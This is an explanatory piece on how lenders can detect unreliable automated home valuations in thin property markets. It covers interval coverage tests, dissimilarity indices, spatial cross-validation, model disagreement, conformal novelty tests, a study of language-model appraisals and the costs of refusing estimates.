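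Severe overconfidence is easier to detect than you might expect from the 31-point margin. Suppose a lender checks whether sale prices fall inside the model's 90 percent prediction intervals, and investigates if 6 or fewer of 10 do, or 79 or fewer of 96. The table shows how often the lender would investigate, assuming the homes' errors are independent.

| True coverage in the thin market | Chance with 10 homes | Chance with 96 homes |
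|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1–2% |
| 80% | 12% | 75% |
| 52% | 79% | Nearly 100% |

If a model's 90 percent intervals contained only 52 percent of prices for thin-market homes, a lender could usually detect the problem from just the 10 such homes in an ordinary random sample. The lender would have to examine those 10 homes separately, because coverage over the whole sample could still be almost exactly 90 percent. Ten homes would usually be too few to detect a drop to 80 percent coverage, even though that drop doubles the share of prices outside the intervals.

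Checking many segments also produces false alarms. If a lender examined 20 segments of 10 homes each, there would be about a 23 percent chance that at least one would trigger an investigation even if every interval were calibrated correctly. The lender could test more homes in any flagged segment before changing its policy.

The American rule allows all of this but does not clearly require any of it. A lender could test overall PPE10 on a random sample, get a high result, and reasonably believe it had met the testing standard. The European criteria give a bank more reason to ask about local data, but it could still follow them without checking coverage by area. So neither set of rules is likely to expose local overconfidence unless a lender, outside tester or examiner decides to look for it.

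## How to detect a prediction made too far from the data

A lender that compares estimates with sale prices discovers a bad estimate only after making the loan. To reject the estimate before lending, it needs a warning based only on the home's recorded features, the training data and the model. The warning might come from the home's distance from the training data, from disagreement between models, or from a statistical test for unfamiliar cases, but each of these can miss large errors.

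### Distance from the nearest sale

Ecologists face a similar problem when they map soil or plants across a continent from a few field samples. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) proposes a dissimilarity index, which measures how far a new case is from the nearest training example. The index defines a model's area of applicability, the range of cases similar enough to the training data for the model's test results to apply.

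Suppose a model values homes by floor area and age, and a lender wants to know whether to trust its estimate for a large old farmhouse. The method has six steps:

1. Divide each feature by its standard deviation in the training data. If these are 30 square meters and 20 years, a difference of 60 square meters counts as 2 and a difference of 60 years as 3.
2. Multiply each feature by its importance in the model, measured for example by how much the error grows when the analyst shuffles that feature's values. If floor area has an importance of 2 and age an importance of 1, the two differences become 4 and 3.
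3. Find the nearest training sale. If the farmhouse's nearest sale differs from it by 60 square meters and 60 years, the distance is √(4² + 3²) = 5.
4. Divide by the average distance between all pairs of training sales. If that average is 2.7, the farmhouse's dissimilarity index is 1.85.
5. Calculate the same index for every training sale, measuring to the nearest sale in a different fold, meaning a different one of the groups that cross-validation holds out in turn.
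6. Remove the outliers from these values and take the largest one left as the threshold. An outlier is a value above the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the quartiles. With quartiles of 0.05 and 0.15, the limit is 0.30, so the threshold might be 0.29.

The farmhouse is far outside the area of applicability. A home that differs from its nearest sale by only 3 square meters and 3 years has a distance of 0.25 and an index of 0.09, so it is inside the area.

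Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated prediction tasks covering Europe. They calculated the target values from climate records, so they knew the right answer everywhere. For each task, they trained a random forest on 25 to 100 points. The forest's error matched its cross-validation error on average inside the area of applicability, but was much larger outside it. In one example, with values between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside.

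These simulations suit the method because the climate variables fully determined the values, so most of the error came from unfamiliar conditions. House prices also contain noise, which distance does not measure. A run-down home and a renovated one with identical records have the same index, even though the model overvalues the first and undervalues the second. Meyer and Pebesma therefore call the area of applicability a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee of them.

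The index also depends on choices that have no effect on the prediction. If the largest home in the training data is 200 square meters, a house of 400 is almost 7 standard deviations away from it. If the analyst uses the logarithm of floor area instead, the distance falls to about 3 standard deviations, although a random forest would predict the same value for the house. The threshold is also a matter of judgment. Meyer and Pebesma (2020) originally set it at the 95th percentile of the training values, which gives 0.59 in the example above, compared with 0.64 under the later rule.

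The distance index also ignores how many similar sales there are, which matters especially in thin markets. If a single farmhouse has sold, the next one like it has an index near zero, even though its estimate may depend on that one sale. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) therefore count the training examples within the threshold distance. In their simulations, when the training points were spread at random, this count explained 74 percent of the variation in error across the map, and the distance index explained 57 percent. When the points were clustered, the figures were 71 and 40 percent.

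Counting comparable sales should also help detect house price predictions made too far from the data, but the first few sales reduce the error most, so a count of 200 is hardly more reassuring than a count of 50.

### Holding out random homes or whole areas

The threshold and the measured error both depend on how the analyst divides the data for cross-validation. In a random split, the training data still include neighbors of most test homes, as well as similar homes and sales from the same month. Blocked validation makes the test harder by removing a whole area, property type or period from the training data.

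| Held out | Left in the training data | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random homes | Neighbors, similar homes and sales from the same months | Accuracy among plentiful recent sales |
| Whole areas | Similar homes elsewhere | Accuracy where nothing has sold |
| One property type | Other types in the same places | Accuracy for a type with no recorded sales |
| The latest period | Older sales everywhere | Accuracy when valuing today's homes from past sales |

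Cook County uses the last of these designs when it holds back its most recent sales, and Tesseract Academy held out whole areas in Wales.

*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-known case for blocking. Observations close together in space or time, or from the same group, tend to be alike, so a random split tests a model on near copies of its training data. Across their simulations and case studies, Roberts and colleagues found blocking "nearly universally more appropriate" than random splitting for predicting new data or unfamiliar conditions. They recommend it wherever data have such structure, even if the model's errors show no visible correlation.

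How the data are split for validation can substantially change a model's measured R². *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a global map of soil worms whose R² fell from 0.46 under a random split to 0.19 under a spatial one.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that the lower accuracy reported by spatial cross-validation may also be wrong. They treated an existing map of forest biomass in the Amazon as the truth and drew 500 samples of 500 points from it for each of three sampling patterns. They then trained a random forest on each sample and compared the error estimated by each kind of cross-validation with the real error over the whole map. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the sample points were evenly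 or randomly spread, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. Two spatial methods, which kept test points far from the training data, overestimated the error under all three patterns.

The spatial methods failed because they tested the model only far from the sample points, while most of the map was close to one. Suppose a model's average error is 10 percent for homes with recent sales nearby and 20 percent for homes without. If 5 percent of the homes to be valued have no recent sales nearby, the true average error is 10.5 percent. A random split would give an estimate of about 10 percent, which is nearly right, and a test that held out whole areas would give about 20. If half the homes had no recent sales nearby, the true average would be 15 percent and both estimates would be off by 5 points.

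Wadoux and colleagues recommend testing a model on a random sample of the whole area. An ecologist can visit randomly chosen spots in a forest and measure the trees, but an unsold home has no sale price to observe. The closest equivalent would be to have appraisers value a random sample of homes.

As a compromise, Linnenbrink and colleagues propose choosing the folds so that the distances between test and training points resemble those at which the model will be used. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes free software that does this. In simulations based on the same Amazon map, the matched folds gave reliable error estimates when the sample was random, uneven or clustered. They underestimated the error when the model had to predict for an entirely new region, because no way of dividing the existing data can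 reproduce conditions that are missing from all of it.

A lender can avoid much of this dispute by measuring error separately for homes with and without sales nearby. Wadoux and colleagues object to using blocked tests, which hold out whole areas, to measure the accuracy of a whole map. But a lender deciding whether to accept an estimate for a home with no sales nearby needs the error for such homes, and a blocked test is more relevant for that. For other homes, the lender can use a random split or, better, a test on later sales.

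The choice between random and blocked folds also affects the area of applicability. In a simulation with tightly clustered training points, Meyer and Pebesma found a cross-validation error of 0.019 with random folds and 0.036 when they held out whole clusters. The random folds also gave a much lower threshold, so the smaller error applied only to places very close to the training points. An analyst who reported the error from random folds with the area from blocked folds would be claiming the smaller error for places where it does not apply.

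### When models agree and are all wrong

Disagreement between models seems to be a sign that the data are insufficient. If several models fit the known sales equally well but value another home very differently, those sales are not enough to determine its worth. Some providers, including Veros, already treat such disagreement as a reason for lower confidence.

However, models that share an assumption can make similar predictions far from the data, which can make a wrong estimate look precise. Suppose an analyst trains 100 trees on different random samples of homes between 80 and 200 square meters. In each tree, the leaf for the largest homes has an average price between €425,000 and €435,000. The trees therefore differ by at most €10,000 on a house of 190 square meters, and by no more than that on a house of 400 square meters, because each tree puts both houses in the same leaf. If prices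 keep rising in a straight line with size and the larger house is worth €850,000, every tree's estimate is at least €415,000 too low.

Meyer and Pebesma illustrate this with a random forest whose prediction interval, built from the spread of its trees' predictions, stays the same width however far the input moves beyond the training data. In their European example, the spread and the true error were large in different places. The dissimilarity index followed the error more closely, with a correlation of 0.71.

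Comparing models of different mathematical forms works better. The straight line, the logarithmic line, the tree and the Gaussian process gave the 400-square-meter house values from about €340,000 to €1.6 million, so a lender who ran all four would know that something was wrong. But one badly chosen model can produce disagreement about ordinary homes, so the analyst should include only models that perform well where there are many sales.

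Comparing different kinds of model does not help when they share the same faulty data. If most of the homes that sold were renovated and the records do not show it, a linear model, a decision tree and a Gaussian process will all overvalue the unrenovated homes next door by about the same amount. Disagreement between models is a sign that there is too little data to determine the prediction, but models can agree even when prices are noisy or the recorded sales are unrepresentative.

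### Statistical tests for unfamiliar homes

A distance or a measure of disagreement is only a number until someone decides how large is too large. A novelty test makes that decision with a known rate of false alarms. The analyst scores each home for strangeness, perhaps with the dissimilarity index, and compares the new home's score with those of n calibration homes that were not used to build the score. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, give the standard formula:

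p = (1 + number of calibration homes with a score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 2 of 99 calibration homes score at least as high as the new one, p is 3/100, or 0.03. A lender who flags every home with a p-value of 0.05 or less will flag at most 5 percent of homes that come from the same population as the calibration homes. The reasoning is the same as for conformal intervals and also requires the homes to be exchangeable. With only nine calibration homes, p cannot be below 0.1, so this lender would never flag a home.

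The choice of calibration homes matters just as much. Suppose 10 percent of them are in thin markets, and every thin-market home scores higher than every ordinary one. A new thin-market home is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the top tenth of scores, so the 5 percent cutoff flags only half of such homes. The test works as designed, because thin-market homes are not very unusual in the calibration set. If the lender calibrated on ordinary homes alone, it would flag every thin-market home, along with about 5 percent of ordinary ones.

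A home can also have ordinary features in an unusual combination, such as 180 square meters of floor area and one bedroom. To detect this, Wu and colleagues compare each case mainly with others that resemble it in some respects, so a home's number of bedrooms, for example, would be judged against that of homes of similar size. This leaves fewer cases to compare with, a particular problem when data are sparse, but their method makes up some of the loss by also using the new cases awaiting a decision. That could suit property valuation, since records of unsold homes far outnumber sales. Their proof that the method controls false alarms assumes that the new cases have the same mix of sizes as the calibration cases. This may not be true of a lender's portfolio, although they report that the method tolerates some differences.

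Neither distance nor a novelty test can detect a change in what buyers will pay. If a town's main employer closes and prices fall by 20 percent, every home there still has the same floor area, age and location. Only new sales would reveal the fall, and a thin market produces few of them.

The evidence that these signals work for house prices is uneven. Researchers have tested conformal intervals on sales in several cities and tried blocked validation on property in Wales. Pollestad and Oust used a computed measure of uncertainty to choose among Oslo apartments. But the experiments described here on the dissimilarity index and on counts of similar examples used environmental data, mostly simulated, with much less noise. The false-alarm guarantee for novelty tests is mathematical, so it also applies to homes if they are exchangeable, but it does not show that the flagged homes have larger valuation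 errors. Researchers could check all of these signals on existing sales by holding out whole areas, calculating each signal for the held-out homes, and measuring how well it predicts the errors.

### Asking a language model for a price and a range

A general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, can value a home from a written description and state how sure it is. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (Geerts, Reusens and colleagues, 2025) tested three such models on 1,000 homes in each of four markets. For each home, the models received ten comparables with prices, half close by and half with similar features. They were then asked for a price and for a range with a 90 percent chance of containing the true price. The table compares the two larger models with boosted trees, whose intervals came from conformal prediction. The Barcelona prices are asking prices.

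| Market | Average error, GPT-4o-mini | Average error, Llama 3.1 70B | Average error, boosted trees | Prices in range, GPT-4o-mini | Prices in range, Llama 3.1 70B | Prices in range, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King County, US | 19% | 19% | 14% | 35.5% | 57.5% | 90.5% |
| Flanders, Belgium | 32% | 34% | 26% | 25.8% | 51.4% | 90.5% |
| Barcelona, Spain | 18% | 18% | 16% | 40.3% | 64.0% | 86.2% |
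| Beijing, China | 41% | 40% | 11% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 85.1% |

The language models' prices were reasonable outside Beijing, given that they had only ten examples and the boosted trees had thousands. When the models were given a market report and ten nearby sales, their error in King County fell to 13.9 percent, about the same as the trees' error. That was the best result from twelve different prompts, so it may slightly understate the models' usual error.

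The stated ranges were much worse than the price estimates. GPT-4o-mini's ranges in King County averaged $98,000 wide, less than a third of the width the boosted trees needed to contain 90 percent of actual prices. A lender that relied on these ranges would accept many estimates it should have questioned.

In Beijing, the language models' errors clustered tightly around 40 percent, so most were probably in the same direction. Old comparables in a fast-changing market could produce this pattern, and Geerts and colleagues also blame the strong price trend. Giving Llama 3.1 70B a market report reduced its error there to 33 percent.

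A lender could correct a language model's price ranges with split conformal prediction, which needs only a list of past estimates and the matching sale prices. The lender would ask the model to value several hundred homes that have sold and measure its errors. Geerts and colleagues write that conformal prediction would require access to the model's internal structure, which companies do not usually provide, but the split version does not require it. Like other conformal intervals, the corrected ranges might still be too narrow in markets with few sales.

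The results are for whole markets, so they do not show how the models perform where few homes have sold. The closest test to a thin market was pricing a home without comparables, which generally gave the largest errors. In the Welsh test, language models did worse than a regression in most areas. All the models in both studies date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so these figures probably understate what a language model can now do.

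Language models can also supply data instead of prices. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (Hossain, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses one to extract facts from listing descriptions, such as how close a home is to the town center, and a separate model to predict the price. This might reduce price noise by recording features missing from public records, but it would not help with homes that have never been listed.

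### What it costs to refuse an estimate

Once a lender has a warning signal, it can abstain, which means it rejects the estimate and orders an appraisal. Suppose it values 1,000 homes, 900 ordinary and 100 in thin markets. The model misses the sale price by more than 10 percent for 20 percent of the ordinary homes and 50 percent of the thin-market ones.

| Policy | Estimates refused | Misses among accepted estimates | Miss rate |
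|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 230 of 1,000 | 23% |
| Refuse half the thin-market homes | 50 | 205 of 950 | 21.6% |
| Refuse every thin-market home | 100 | 180 of 900 | 20% |
| Refuse every thin-market home and 45 ordinary ones by mistake | 145 | 171 of 855 | 20% |

Even perfect detection of thin markets reduces the miss rate by only 3 points, because 180 of the 230 misses are on ordinary homes. The benefit is larger if misses in thin markets are also bigger, since a 40 percent error can cost a lender far more than an 11 percent one. In the last row, the lender uses the novelty test calibrated on ordinary homes and orders 45 more appraisals. The miss rate stays the same because the ordinary homes the test rejects are no harder to value than those it accepts.

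If the lender rejects the model's estimates for all 100 thin-market homes, it also rejects 50 that were within 10 percent of the price. It cannot tell which 50 these are, so it pays for two appraisals for every miss it replaces. Replacing a miss helps only if appraisers are more accurate than the model on such homes, and researchers have not yet tested this fairly.

These costs may fall mostly on one group of people. Suppose thin markets contain 5 percent of one group's homes and 40 percent of another's, and the model has the same miss rates as before.

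| Outcome | Group with 5% in thin markets | Group with 40% in thin markets |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate if the lender accepts everything | 21.5% | 32% |
| Share refused if it refuses half the thin-market homes | 2.5% | 20% |
| Miss rate among the rest | 20.8% | 27.5% |
| Share refused if it refuses every thin-market home | 5% | 40% |
| Miss rate among the rest | 20% | 20% |

Refusing every thin-market home makes accepted estimates equally accurate for both groups, but people in the second group are eight times as likely to wait for an appraisal. Testing only the accepted estimates would show no difference between the groups. Accepting every estimate avoids the delay but leaves the second group with many more bad valuations. A lender therefore has to track both refusals and errors for each group.

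The lender can reduce the burden of refusals on borrowers. It could accept an uncertain estimate for a small loan, where the home would be worth more than the debt even if the estimate were far off, and order an appraisal only for larger loans. It could also spread the cost of appraisals across all its borrowers. If an appraisal costs $600, the 100 appraisals in the first example would add $60 to each of the 1,000 loans, although owners of homes in thin markets would still have to wait for an appraisal.
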